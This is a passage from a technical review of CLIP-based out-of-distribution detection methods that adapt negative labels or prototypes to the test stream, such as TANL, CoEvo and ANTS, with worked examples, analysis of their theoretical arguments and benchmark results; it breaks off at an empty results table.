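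How long such a mistake lasts depends on each method's rule for discarding. DCAC discards any stored image after admitting 20 more to the same class. AdaNeg and OODD keep an image with an extreme score until enough images with more extreme scores arrive, which may never happen. CLIPScope never discards a count, so the effect of an early run of outliers fades only as the total grows.

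## Choosing negative words in the light of the test images

AdaNeg stores images but keeps NegLabel's 10,000 words unchanged. Three later methods change the words. TANL searches a dictionary for words that the presumed outliers resemble, CoEvo adds a few words for each image it can classify with confidence, and ANTS uses a second AI model to write new text. TANL and CoEvo also use adapted-score admission, in which the images already stored affect the score that determines whether the next one is stored.

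### How TANL ranks the dictionary

TANL, the method in Zhang and colleagues' *Activation Matters*, rests on a quantity called activation, which measures how strongly a set of images resembles a word. For each image, TANL computes a softmax over the class names and every word in the corpus, the collection of candidate words, and takes the share that falls on the word in question. The activation is the average of that share over the set. For a set of images *X* and a word *y*, with *C* class names and *N* corpus words,

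$$\mathrm{Act}(X,y)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{v}\in X}\frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t}_y)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C}e^{\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t}_i)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(\mathbf{v},\hat{\mathbf{t}}_j)/\tau}}$$

where the vectors **t**ᵢ belong to the class names and the vectors **t̂**ⱼ to the corpus words. The default corpus has about 70,000 nouns and adjectives from WordNet, so on ImageNet each softmax covers 71,000 labels. Plain average cosines worked much worse in place of the softmax shares, probably because CLIP's cosines for matching and non-matching pairs lie so close together.

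A good negative label has a high activation on outliers and a low one on ID images. Zhang and colleagues used the true labels of ImageNet and Places to check how many of NegLabel's words fit that description. A small group had a high activation on the Places photographs. Most had about the same activation on both collections, and including them raised FPR95 slightly. Some had a higher activation on ImageNet, and including these raised it a great deal.

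The test images come without true labels, so TANL keeps two queues of 300 image vectors, one for presumed outliers and one for presumed ID images. It ranks every corpus word by its activation on the first queue minus its activation on the second and uses the top 1,000 as negative labels. Suppose the outlier queue holds only the ferry from the earlier example, the ID queue holds only the cat, and the labels are still cat, dog, boat and plant. "Boat" has an activation of 0.999 on the ferry and 0.0003 on the cat, a difference of almost 1. "Plant" has 0.0009 on both, a difference of practically zero, so it ranks below "boat".

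TANL starts with both queues full. The outlier queue holds the vectors of 300 random-noise images, and the ID queue holds the text vectors of 300 randomly chosen class names. Each new image replaces the oldest entry in its queue, so the initial vectors gradually drop out and the word list adapts to the most recent outliers.

TANL's admission rule has the same form as AdaNeg's but a narrower gap, 0.2 instead of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, TANL stores an image as an outlier if it scores below 0.4 and as ID if it scores 0.6 or above. The larger difference is that AdaNeg applies the rule to NegLabel's fixed score, while TANL applies it to its own current score, which depends on the words it has selected and therefore on the images in the queues. DDE (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs*) ranks words by the same difference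 in activation but admits images by the NegLabel score, so its ranking does not depend on images admitted by an adapted score.

A second version of TANL also uses the batch it is currently scoring. It computes activations on the presumed outliers and presumed ID images in that batch and averages them with the activations from the queues, giving the batch a weight of 5% and the queues 95%. The batch's 5% has little effect when the batch has 256 images, but it matters when images arrive one at a time. Each image in a full queue then contributes about 0.3% of the average, while a presumed outlier that has just arrived contributes 5% alone, so the words closest to it can move to the top of the list just before TANL scores it. Giving the batch more than 5% made detection worse.

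### The words that TANL finds

When the outliers came from Textures, the three highest-ranked words were "grating", "polka dot" and "pothole". Textures has categories called "polka-dotted" and "potholed", so TANL came close to recovering two of the true labels from unlabeled images. "Grating" had a lead of 0.0022, more than 150 times the 0.000014 that each of the 71,000 labels would receive if the softmax divided its total equally. With iNaturalist, the top words were "western poison oak", "blue-eyed grass" and "poison oak".

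The lowest-ranked words show why TANL subtracts the activation on ID images. "Iditarod", an Alaskan sled-dog race, came last for both Textures and iNaturalist, presumably because ImageNet has classes for huskies and dog sleds. "Capuchin", a monkey that is also an ImageNet class, was close to the bottom for Textures. Used as negative words, both would make ordinary ID photographs look more like OOD images.

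However, most of the useful information comes from the presumed outliers. Ranking words by their activation on these images alone gave a much lower FPR95 than ranking them by low activation on the presumed ID images alone, and using both gave the lowest. For Textures, the outliers alone produced the same top three words as the difference in activation between the two sets. Using the ID images alone ranked "saxifrage", a flowering plant, first, because many words that match the ID images poorly also match the outliers poorly.

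### A score that favours the top of the list

NegLabel's formula treats all negative labels alike. TANL instead computes that formula once with only the top-ranked word, again with the top two, and so on up to all *M* words, and averages the results. Let *P* be the sum of the softmax terms for the class names and *n*ⱼ the term for the word ranked *j*:

$$S=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{P}{P+n_1+n_2+\dots+n_m}$$

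If three words are ranked "boat", "harbour" and "plant", and three images each resemble just one of them, then for each image the matching word has a term three times as large as *P*, and the other two words have terms close to zero.

| Image resembles | "boat" only | "boat", "harbour" | All three words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "boat" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "harbour" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
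| "plant" | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

NegLabel's formula would give all three images 0.25. The average counts "boat" three times and "plant" once. With 1,000 words, the first word is in every list and the last is in only one, so an ID image that resembles the last word loses less than 0.001 of its score.

Zhang and colleagues also tried weighting each word explicitly in proportion to its activation. Multiplying the softmax terms by the weights gave an average FPR95 of 10.95% on the four-set benchmark, compared with 9.81% for the growing lists. Putting the weights inside the exponent raised FPR95 to 99.96%, because a few heavily weighted words made up almost all of the total for every image, ID or OOD.

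The growing lists also make FPR95 less sensitive to the number of words. FPR95 rises as lower-ranked words are added, but much less with growing lists than with NegLabel's formula. The rise is expected from the mathematical argument that extra words help only if outliers resemble them more than ID images do.

The following table gives FPR95 for the parts of TANL on OpenOOD, with ImageNet as the ID set.

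| Version | Near-OOD (%) | Far-OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 69.45 | 23.73 |
| Words chosen from the queues | 61.57 | 17.52 |
| Words chosen from the queues and the current batch | 60.85 | 17.25 |
| Words from the queues, with the growing-list score | 60.59 | 17.27 |
| All parts | 60.06 | 17.21 |
| All parts, but with the admission score frozen at the start | 63.00 | 19.04 |

Choosing the words accounts for 7.9 of the 9.4 points gained on near-OOD sets and for nearly all of the gain on far-OOD sets. The score contributes a larger share of the gain on the four-set benchmark, where average FPR95 fell from 25.40% to 12.91% with the new words alone and to 9.81% with the growing lists added.

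In the last row, the queues and the words still change, but TANL decides which images to store using a fixed score, based on the words it chose using noise images and class names. This version keeps about 70% of the gain over NegLabel. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to "mutual enhancement", in which better words help select better images, which in turn lead to better words. The comparison is somewhat unfair to fixed-score admission because a score built from noise images is crude. Admitting images by the ordinary NegLabel score, as DDE does, would have been a stronger test.

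### A threshold that splits the scores into two clusters

AdaNeg uses a threshold of 0.5 for every stream, but the best threshold for TANL differed between near-OOD and far-OOD sets. TANL and CoEvo therefore derive the threshold from the scores.

The procedure comes from *On the Robustness of Open-World Test-Time Training* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which deals with image classifiers that keep training during use. Li, Xu and colleagues noticed that the distribution of scores in a mixed stream has two peaks, one for familiar images and one for outliers. Their method tries every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one that gives the smallest sum of the score variances on the two sides.

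Suppose six images score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 puts three close scores on each side, and the variances of the two groups add up to 0.003. A threshold of 0.12 puts 0.15 with the three high scores, and the sum rises to 0.107. The method selects 0.5 because its sum is lower, which requires no labels.

*Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) brought the procedure to CLIP by applying it to MCM's score. CoEvo follows this version but uses its own score, and TANL applies the procedure to the scores of the latest 20,000 images. All these versions weight the two variances equally, however many images are on each side. Otsu's method, an older image-processing technique that *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses for OOD scores, weights each variance by that side's share of the images.

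This difference matters when outliers are rare. For example, a stream might contain 900 ID images that score 0.95, 90 unusual ID images that score 0.60, and 10 outliers that score 0.10. A threshold between 0.10 and 0.60 gives a variance of about 0.010 above it and zero below. A threshold between 0.60 and 0.95 gives zero above and 0.0225 below. The equal-weight sum is smaller for the first threshold, which correctly separates the outliers from the ID images. Otsu's method weights each variance by its side's share of the images. This reduces the second threshold's sum to 0.00225 and leaves the first's at about 0.010, so the method selects the second and groups the 90 unusual ID images with the outliers.

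Both versions always divide the scores into two groups, so neither can detect that a stream has no outliers. Cao and colleagues train a small detector on images that CLIP has sorted, and they found that the detector labels many ID images as outliers when every image in the stream is ID. They add images of random noise during adaptation so that the detector always has some real outliers to learn from. TANL's score history also starts with scores for noise images and class names, but none of these remain after 20,000 test images.

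The threshold affects only which images a method stores, since FPR95 and AUROC do not use it. Zhang and colleagues found that the automatic threshold generally did about as well as the best one they found by hand. In Tang and colleagues' tests of CoEvo, the automatic threshold beat every fixed threshold from 0.1 to 0.9.

### CoEvo: new words for every confident case

CoEvo starts with NegLabel's words and an image memory like AdaNeg's. Each image goes through the same steps:

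1. CoEvo computes a text score with NegLabel's formula and an image score from the stored photographs, then combines them at 80% and 20%.
2. If the combined score is clearly below the threshold, CoEvo presumes that the image is an outlier and adds the five corpus words nearest to it to the negative labels. If the score is clearly above, CoEvo presumes that the image is ID and adds the five farthest words. An image between the two limits changes nothing.
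3. CoEvo stores the image itself in the matching row. Words that have just joined the list get rows of their own.
4. It computes both scores again and combines them at 20% for text and 80% for images to get the final score.

The canoe and the sleeping cat from the AdaNeg example both had a text score of 0.546, but their image scores were 0 and 1. CoEvo's first score is 0.44 for the canoe and 0.64 for the cat. With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.1, the limits are 0.45 and 0.55, so CoEvo stores the canoe as an outlier and the cat as ID. It can store the canoe because the memory already holds the photograph of the ferry. AdaNeg stored neither image because it used only the text score to decide.

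Tang and colleagues give two different formulas for the lower limit. For a threshold δ and a margin γ, they put it at δ − γ(1 − δ) in one place and at δ(1 − γ) in others. The two agree when δ is 0.5. For a threshold of 0.3 and a margin of 0.5, the first formula gives −0.05, which no score can fall below, and the second gives 0.15.

Adding the nearest words can help with images like the brick wall from the first example, because another wall with a low enough score would add words such as "masonry" to the list. The farthest words are harder to justify. Tang and colleagues argue that they cover more of the space outside the ID classes. But a word chosen for being unlike a photograph of a dog gets almost none of that photograph's softmax probability, and there is no reason to expect it to resemble the outliers in the stream.

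As Tang and colleagues describe the rule, the list can only grow. They exclude words that are already on it, so every admitted image adds five new ones. If the corpus has 70,000 words and the list starts with 10,000, then 12,000 admitted images would add all the rest, leaving no selection. They mention no upper limit, so anyone reproducing the method has to check whether the code applies one. They also describe no check that a new word is far from the class names. If CoEvo mistook a husky for an outlier, it could add "sled dog" to the negative labels, which would lower the score of every later husky.

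In *TINS*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) identify both dangers and measure how much the remedies help. TINS learns a text vector for each presumed outlier by gradient descent, so it is not training-free, and it uses 16 labelled images per class. Without safeguards, its average FPR95 on the four-set benchmark was 44.32%, far worse than NegLabel's. Dividing the negative vectors into groups and averaging within each group, which stops the score from falling as the list grows, reduced it to 24.00%. Shuffling the vectors before grouping further reduced it to 9.87%, and training the new vectors to stay away from the ID classes reduced it to 6.68%. In these tests, the size and arrangement of the list mattered more than contamination by ID images.

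CoEvo's ablation tests updating the words and the images separately. NegLabel's average FPR95 in these runs was 24.97%. Updating only the words reduced it to 21.77%, updating only the images to 17.41%, and updating both to 10.22%. Updating only the images does about as well as AdaNeg, which scored 17.10% on the same hardware. Updating the words lowers FPR95 by 3.2 points on its own and by 7.2 points when added to the image memory. The gain may be larger with the image memory because a better text score keeps misplaced photographs out of it, but the ablation doesn't test this.

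Tang and colleagues also compared reversing the weights in step 4 with keeping them at 80% for text. Reversing worked better, and the difference was largest at the default setting. They attribute this to text being more reliable at first and photographs later. But the reversal happens for every image, including the first, so it does not depend on how full the memory is. The reversal does little harm at the start because a row without photographs contains the vector of its word, which makes the two scores nearly the same. The comparison mainly shows that the final score should give more weight to images than to words.

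Adding more than five words per image did not improve detection further and eventually made it slightly worse, because the extra words were redundant or matched poorly. Widening the admission margin helped up to a point. CoEvo processed 408 images per second, compared with 504 for AdaNeg and 962 for NegLabel.

### ANTS: asking another model for the words

*ANTS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the dictionary search with a multimodal language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The default is LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

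ANTS first discards every past test image with a NegLabel score of 0.9 or more, then treats the lower-scoring half of the remainder as presumed outliers. This is fixed-score admission, because the new text never changes the NegLabel score. But because ANTS takes half of whatever remains, it always presumes that some images are outliers. If a stream has 50,000 ID images and 100 outliers, and 5% of the ID images and all of the outliers score below 0.9, then 2,600 images remain. At least 1,200 of the 1,300 presumed outliers are then ID images.

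The language model describes each presumed outlier in fewer than eight words and is instructed not to mention the ID class that CLIP assigned to it. One published description is "A boat on water under a cloudy sky." These descriptions become negative labels. Descriptions of about eight words worked best, while labels of under three words and much longer sentences did worse.

Descriptions like this don't help with near-OOD images. If the outlier is an unlisted breed of dog, "a brown dog on grass" fits ID dogs just as well. For these cases, ANTS asks the model for five class names that look like both the image and its predicted ID class, such as donut, pastry, muffin, bread and croissant. It does this only for the 8% of ID classes that CLIP has predicted most often in the stream so far, on the assumption that outliers are concentrated in a few predicted classes. If CLIP predicts a class often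 only because that class is common in the stream, ANTS produces look-alike names for a class that attracts no outliers. CLIPScope's counters have the same weakness.

ANTS computes one score with the descriptions and another with the look-alike names, then takes a weighted average. If the presumed outliers average *a* on the first score and *b* on the second, the first score gets the weight (1 − *a*)/((1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)). When *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.6, the descriptions identify the outliers better and get a weight of 0.69.

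Zhu and colleagues tested the parts on OpenOOD. Their own run of NegLabel gives slightly different figures from those in the TANL table.

| Negative text | Near-OOD FPR95 (%) | Far-OOD FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel's words | 68.18 | 27.34 |
| Descriptions, without selecting presumed outliers | 74.48 | 43.87 |
| Descriptions of presumed outliers | 73.70 | 19.22 |
| Look-alike names for all classes | 74.36 | 53.82 |
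| Look-alike names for the most-predicted 8% of classes | 63.11 | 23.44 |
| Both kinds of text, equal weights | 62.05 | 21.65 |
| Both kinds of text, adaptive weights | 60.98 | 15.38 |

The descriptions made near-OOD detection 5.5 points worse than NegLabel's. The look-alike names alone supplied about 70% of the near-OOD gain, but only when ANTS restricted them to a few classes. Look-alike names for all 1,000 classes mostly describe things that resemble ID images rather than the outliers in the stream, and using them doubled far-OOD FPR95. The adaptive weights mattered most on far-OOD sets, where equal weights did worse than the descriptions alone.

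Even with all its parts, ANTS accepts three in five near-OOD images as ID. TANL's rate on the same sets is 60.06% with a dictionary and no second model, so the language model's knowledge of look-alikes gives ANTS no clear advantage there. Larger language models did better than smaller ones on near-OOD sets, but size made little difference on far-OOD sets.

The second model adds little time. A description takes 72.55 milliseconds and a request for look-alike names takes 28.75, but ANTS makes so few requests that it averages 2.84 milliseconds per image, against 2.61 for NegLabel. These averages imply about one description request for every 400 images, or 150 in a stream of 60,000. That seems too few to fill a list set to hold 10,000 negative labels, and Zhu and colleagues do not explain how ANTS fills it.

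Memory is the larger drawback, and they name it as the method's limitation. Seven billion parameters take about 14 GB at two bytes each, while AdaNeg's whole table for ImageNet takes 215 MB.

### Outliers that the text cannot describe

TANL works only if the corpus contains words for the outliers and CLIP's text encoder can represent their meaning. Zhang and colleagues note that both conditions can fail in medicine, because WordNet has few medical terms and the original CLIP has a limited ability to interpret medical images. They suggest using a specialised corpus and model there.

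Their tests with other dictionaries do not address this limit, because all the images were everyday photographs. Unfiltered WordNet (140,500 words) and a general list of 270,200 words gave near-OOD FPR95 of 60.52% and 60.36%, almost the same as the default corpus. With smaller random samples from the larger list, detection improved with sample size up to about 100,000 words.

Tang and colleagues report the same dependence for CoEvo and add satellite images as another difficult area. CoEvo's image memory is a partial fallback, because a stored photograph of an outlier can help identify similar photographs as outliers even if no word fits them. ANTS does not need a dictionary that covers the outliers, but its language model has to recognise what is in the images, and CLIP's text encoder still has to turn the description into a useful vector.

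## What the mathematical arguments show

Zhang and colleagues support TANL with a formula that Jiang and colleagues derived to explain NegLabel. It describes how the false positive rate changes as the list of negative words grows. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* presents its own theorems about why class names are poor substitutes for images and about a method that learns better substitutes from the stream.

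### Counting matches with negative words

The model replaces the NegLabel score with a count. An image matches a word if their cosine similarity exceeds some cut-off, and the detector rejects images that match too many negative words. Each of the *M* negative words matches an ID image with probability *p*₁ and an outlier with probability *p*₂. If the matches are independent, the count for an ID image has mean *Mp*₁ and variance *Mp*₁(1 − *p*₁), and is approximately normal for large *M*. The same holds for outliers, with *p*₂ in place of *p*₁.

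In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. To accept 95% of ID images, the detector must therefore allow up to *k* matches:

$$k=Mp_1+1.645\sqrt{Mp_1(1-p_1)}$$

FPR95 is the share of outliers with at most *k* matches. Let Φ(*u*) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below its mean plus *u* standard deviations. Then

$$\mathrm{FPR95}=\Phi(u),\qquad u=\frac{k-Mp_2}{\sqrt{Mp_2(1-p_2)}}=1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{p_2(1-p_2)}}-\frac{\sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

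Suppose *M* = 1,000, *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.02. An ID image matches 10 words on average, with a standard deviation of 3.15, so the limit *k* is 15.2. An outlier matches 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.43. The limit is 1.09 standard deviations below the outliers' mean, so about 14% of outliers pass. If *p*₂ is also 0.01, the two groups have the same distribution and 95% of outliers pass, so the words don't help separate outliers from ID images.

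The derivative with respect to *M* shows what another word does:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FPR95}}{\partial M}=-\frac{\varphi(u)\,(p_2-p_1)}{2\sqrt{M}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

Here φ(*u*) is the height of the normal curve at *u*. Both φ(*u*) and the denominator are always positive, so the sign depends only on *p*₂ − *p*₁. Adding words lowers the error if *p*₁ is below *p*₂ and raises it if *p*₁ is above *p*₂. In the example, each extra word lowers the error by about 0.025 percentage points.

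The derivative holds *p*₁ and *p*₂ fixed, so it assumes that new words are as good as the old ones. If we add 9,000 words that match both kinds of image with probability 0.01, FPR95 rises from 14% to 73%, because the new matches add noise but no information. Even if the new words match outliers slightly more often, with probability 0.0105, FPR95 is 57%. A new word therefore has to match outliers more often by a large enough margin to make up for the noise it adds. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that words with similar activation on both kinds of image made detection slightly worse.

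### Where the model breaks down

With 10,000 words instead of 1,000, the formula gives an FPR95 of about one in a billion. NegLabel's measured FPR95 with 10,000 words is 25.40%, and it gets worse with longer lists. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that adding words cannot keep helping indefinitely, since later words overlap with earlier ones or distinguish the two groups less well.

Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, changed the model to produce this rise. NegLabel takes the words farthest from the class names first, so they let *p*₁ grow with the share of the dictionary in use until it equals *p*₂. As the share grows, the error first falls and then rises. If *p*₁ grows linearly, the best share under their simplification of accepting only 50% of ID images is one third, or about 23,000 words from a dictionary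 of 70,000. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, FPR95 was lowest with 10,000 words and had risen only to 26.56% with 20,000, so the predicted shape is right and the predicted minimum is in roughly the right place. But the revised model keeps *p*₂ constant, which is doubtful for near-OOD images such as an unlisted breed of dog, which will match words close to the class names more often than distant ones.

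The result depends heavily on the words being independent. If the 1,000 words in the example are really 500 pairs of exact synonyms, they carry the information of 500 words, and FPR95 rises from 14% to 33%. Chen and colleagues say that larger dictionaries often fail to help partly because of synonyms and rare words that almost no outlier matches. They instead added invented labels that fit many kinds of outlier, such as "white creature" and "communal place", and reduced average FPR95 on the four-set benchmark to 17.51%.

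Jiang and colleagues also prove a version in which each word has its own probability, but it still doesn't allow for differences between images. Suppose one ID image in ten shows a cluttered scene and matches negative words as often as outliers do. To accept 95% of ID images, the detector has to accept half of the cluttered ones, and therefore about half of the outliers. Adding more words of the same quality cannot bring FPR95 below 50%.

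The normal approximation is a smaller problem. The example satisfies Jiang and colleagues' rule that *Mp* and *M*(1 − *p*) should both be at least 5. The exact binomial calculation gives an FPR95 of about 15%, compared with 14% under the approximation.

They also tested the count as a score, with a cosine of 0.25 as the cut-off for a match. Its average FPR95 was 60.97%, against 28.19% for the NegLabel score without groups. The count's FPR95 was 3.47% on iNaturalist but 89.44% on Places, close to the 95% that the model predicts for useless words. The count leaves out the image's similarity to the class names, which evidently helps detection.

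### Probabilities from images the method labelled itself

Zhang and colleagues argue that TANL satisfies *p*₁ < *p*₂ by construction, because it chooses the words whose activation on outliers most exceeds their activation on ID images. But *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that a word matches a true ID image and a true outlier, respectively. TANL instead measures activation, which is an average softmax share, on images that it has classified as ID or outliers itself.

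The effect of wrong sorting is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let *a* be the share of ID images in the outlier queue and *b* the share of outliers in the ID queue. If the misplaced images are typical of their kind, the measured difference for any word is

$$(1-a-b)\times(\text{true activation on outliers}-\text{true activation on ID images})$$

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.05, every difference shrinks to 65% of its true size, but the ranking of the words stays the same and reverses only if *a* + *b* exceeds 1. TANL could therefore tolerate many random errors, although noise affects smaller differences more.

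However, misplaced images are unlikely to be typical. For example, a husky image enters the outlier queue because it resembles some negative word, and it then raises the activation of words such as "sled dog". The formula does not account for such errors.

The share of outliers in the stream affects the result through *a*. If a stream has 50,000 ID images and 100 outliers, and 1% of the ID images and all the outliers score low enough to enter the outlier queue, then five sixths of the images entering it are ID. Even with typical errors and a clean ID queue, only one sixth of the true difference remains.

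### Why a class name is not the best prototype

The argument in *Respecting Modality Gap* begins with an ideal case in which every image has a correct label. A prototype is a vector of length one that represents a class, and the best prototypes are those that minimise the classification loss. If **z**ᵢ is the vector of image *i* and πᵢ the softmax share that it gives to class *y*, the best prototype for *y* is

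$$\mathbf{w}_y=\operatorname{normalize}\Big(\sum_{i\ \text{in}\ y}(1-\pi_i)\,\mathbf{z}_i-\sum_{i\ \text{not in}\ y}\pi_i\,\mathbf{z}_i\Big)$$

A dog photograph with a "dog" share of 0.99 has a weight of only 0.01, while one with a share of 0.6 has a weight of 0.4. A wolf photograph with a "dog" share of 0.3 counts against the prototype with a weight of 0.3.

The best prototype is thus a combination of image vectors and lies in their span, the set of all such combinations. A text vector can have a part outside that span. If the part inside has length ℓ, the squared distance between the text vector and the best prototype is at least 2(1 − ℓ), which is 0.4 for ℓ = 0.8. Rewording the prompt helps only if it brings the text vector closer to the span.

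This theorem supports less than the paper claims. CLIP's vectors have 512 dimensions, so the vectors of a few thousand varied photographs probably span the whole space. In that case ℓ is 1 and the bound is zero. If part of a text vector does lie outside the span, that part is at right angles to every image vector, so its only effect is to scale down all of that label's cosines by the same factor. Detection suffers if the factor differs between labels or the part inside the span points in the wrong direction, and the bound measures neither.

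### Learning prototypes from the stream

The proposed method starts with the text vectors of the class names and NegLabel's 10,000 words, and adjusts them as images arrive. Under fixed-score admission, an image with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 updates the ID prototypes, one with a score of at most 0.05 updates the outlier prototypes, and any other image changes nothing.

Since the images have no labels, CLIP's own softmax shares serve as soft labels. Let *P*_y be the share that CLIP's text vectors give to label *y*, and π_y the share that the current prototypes give it at a temperature of 0.05. Each update is one step of gradient descent, which simplifies to

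$$\mathbf{w}_y\leftarrow\operatorname{normalize}\Big(\mathbf{w}_y+\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}\,(P_y-\pi_y)\,\mathbf{z}\Big)$$

where *n* is the number of images of that kind admitted so far. A prototype moves towards the image if its share is too low and away from it if its share is too high.

Suppose the cat photograph from the earlier example, with cosines of 0.28 to "cat" and 0.24 to "dog", is the first ID image in a task with only those two classes. CLIP gives "cat" a share of 0.98 and the prototypes give it 0.69, so the step is 2 × 0.29 = 0.58. The "cat" prototype's cosine with the photograph rises from 0.28 to 0.67, and the "dog" prototype's falls from 0.24 to −0.33. By the hundredth ID image, the same disagreement would produce a step one tenth as large. Early images, including any that the method admitted by mistake, therefore move the prototypes much further than later ones.

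The method then scores the image by NegLabel's formula with the updated prototypes, so an admitted image affects its own score, as in AdaNeg. It stores one vector per label and no images, which takes about 21.5 MB, a tenth of the size of AdaNeg's table.

Gradient steps change up to 5.6 million numbers while the system is in use, so the method is not training-free by the strict definition, although the paper lists it as such. In practice, it is closer to AdaNeg than to AUTO, which retrains part of the network, because CLIP stays fixed and each update is just a weighted sum.

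### What the experiments found

The table gives FPR95 in percent, with CLIP B/16 for all three methods.

| Benchmark | NegLabel | AdaNeg | Online prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, four-set average | 25.40 | 18.92 | 12.79 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 69.45 | 67.51 | 52.86 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 23.73 | 17.31 | 13.22 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 71.44 | 59.07 | 45.70 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 40.92 | 29.35 | 21.97 |

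The near-OOD gain on ImageNet is the most notable because AdaNeg improved on NegLabel by only two points there. TANL, which the paper does not include, has a better four-set average (9.81%) but is worse on near-OOD (60.06%) and far-OOD (17.21%). It does worse on far-OOD because of OpenImage-O, where its FPR95 is 39.95%, compared with 23.91% for the paper's method.

The most direct test of the claim about class names is a version without negative labels, which updates only the ID prototypes and scores images as MCM does. Its average FPR95 was 30.48%, compared with 43.93% for MCM, but its AUROC on Places was worse, at 88.61% compared with 90.31%. ID prototypes drawn from images therefore work better overall than class names, though the test doesn't show whether this is because they are image vectors or because they come from the test stream.

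In the experiments, the order in which images arrived had little effect on average FPR95. It was 12.79% on shuffled streams, 13.28% when all ID images came first and 13.75% when all outliers came first. When the four outlier sets arrived one after another without a reset, it stayed between 12.60% and 13.50%. The paper's comparison with AdaNeg is uneven, however, because the AdaNeg figures come from its shuffled stream.

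### What the convergence guarantee covers

The paper also proves a bound on regret, which is the total loss of the changing prototypes over a stream minus the loss of the best fixed prototypes, chosen after seeing the whole stream. For *K* labels and *N* images, the regret is at most

$$\Big(\frac{2K}{\rho}+\varepsilon^2\rho\Big)\sqrt{N}$$

where ρ = 0.1 sets the step size and ε is an upper limit on the size of the gradient. The average regret per image therefore shrinks towards zero as the stream grows.

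The theorem's only stated assumption is that such an ε exists, and at a temperature of 0.05 the gradient can never exceed about 28. The stream doesn't have to be in random order, have balanced classes or contain a particular share of outliers. On its face, the guarantee therefore covers every possible stream.

The regret bound is too loose to be informative at the scale of the benchmarks. For 1,000 ID classes and 50,000 images, it allows an average regret of 90 per image, but the loss on one image cannot exceed about 47. The bound becomes informative only after more than 180,000 images.

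The proof also has a gap because it assumes that rescaling two vectors to length one never moves them farther apart. That is true for projection onto a solid ball but not onto its surface. Vectors of length 0.1 that point in opposite directions are 0.2 apart before rescaling and 2 apart afterwards. An update that pushes a prototype slightly away from an image with which it has a positive cosine makes the prototype shorter than length one, so the problem can arise in ordinary use.

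Even a sound and tight version of the theorem would compare the prototypes with CLIP's soft labels, not with the true labels. The theorem covers an update on every image, but the method updates only on the images it admits. Applied to those images alone, the theorem would still hold if half of them were on the wrong side of the split between in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Regret can therefore be low while FPR95 is high, whatever the order of arrival or the share of outliers.

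TANL's formula has no variable for time, order or the share of outliers, and neither argument gives a bound on how much wrongly admitted images can distort later scores. The order experiments are the only direct evidence here on any of these questions. The paper does not vary the share of outliers or deliberately add wrong entries.

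## How much the methods gain on shuffled benchmark streams

To test a detector on a stream, the evaluator shuffles the ID images together with the images of one outlier set and feeds them to the detector in batches. The detector scores each image once, using the current contents of its memory. After the last batch, the evaluator pools all the scores and computes FPR95 and AUROC, then resets the memory to its starting state before the next outlier set. Zhang and Zhang, for example, give AdaNeg an empty memory for each outlier set and report the average of three shuffles. Wu and colleagues use five shuffles for DCAC.

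Each stream therefore contains only one kind of outlier. When the outliers come from SUN, the memory only has to represent scenes, not plants and fabrics as well.

Pooling also makes the ranking compare scores from different moments. For example, a full memory might lower the score of a typical outlier from 0.60 to 0.20 and the score of an unusual ID image from 0.65 to 0.50. The ID image ranks above the outlier both early and late in the stream, but the pooled ranking also compares outliers that arrived early, at 0.60, with ID images that arrived late, at 0.50, and ranks those pairs wrongly. The benchmark thus penalizes score drift, which is reasonable because a user who sets one threshold for the whole stream would make the same errors.

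### How long the streams are

The papers mostly don't report how many images each outlier set contributed to their main tables, so the counts here come from side experiments. Zhang and Zhang ran AdaNeg on 50,000 ImageNet images and 40,000 from SUN. The NegLabel and AdaNeg results in that experiment match their main table to two decimals, so the main SUN test probably used the same images. Zhang and colleagues ran TANL on 50,000 ImageNet images and 49,000 from SSB-hard. Tang and colleagues tested CoEvo with the same 90,000-image SUN design. Outliers make up nearly half of the stream in all three experiments.

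TANL's FPR95 was already well below NegLabel's with fewer than 1,000 images, and it fell further as the stream grew, levelling off at about 10,000. CoEvo's FPR95 on SUN was 5.80% with 900 images and 4.62% with 90,000.

Results from very short streams are noisy. NegLabel does not adapt to the stream, so its expected FPR95 should barely depend on the stream's length. Yet in Tang and colleagues' tests at five lengths, it was 24.00% with 90 images, 17.00% with 900, and between 21% and 23% with 9,000 or more. Zhang and Zhang, who measured only 14.00% for NegLabel with 90 images, explain that the task is easier when there are fewer images than classes. Tang and colleagues repeat that explanation, although NegLabel had its highest FPR95 at that length in their tests. Chance is a better explanation, since 90 images include only about 40 outliers.

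### Average results on ImageNet-1k

The table gives FPR95 in percent on the four standard outlier sets, and the last column gives the average AUROC, also in percent. All results use CLIP B/16. NegLabel and CSP use fixed lists of words, while the other methods use data from the stream.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
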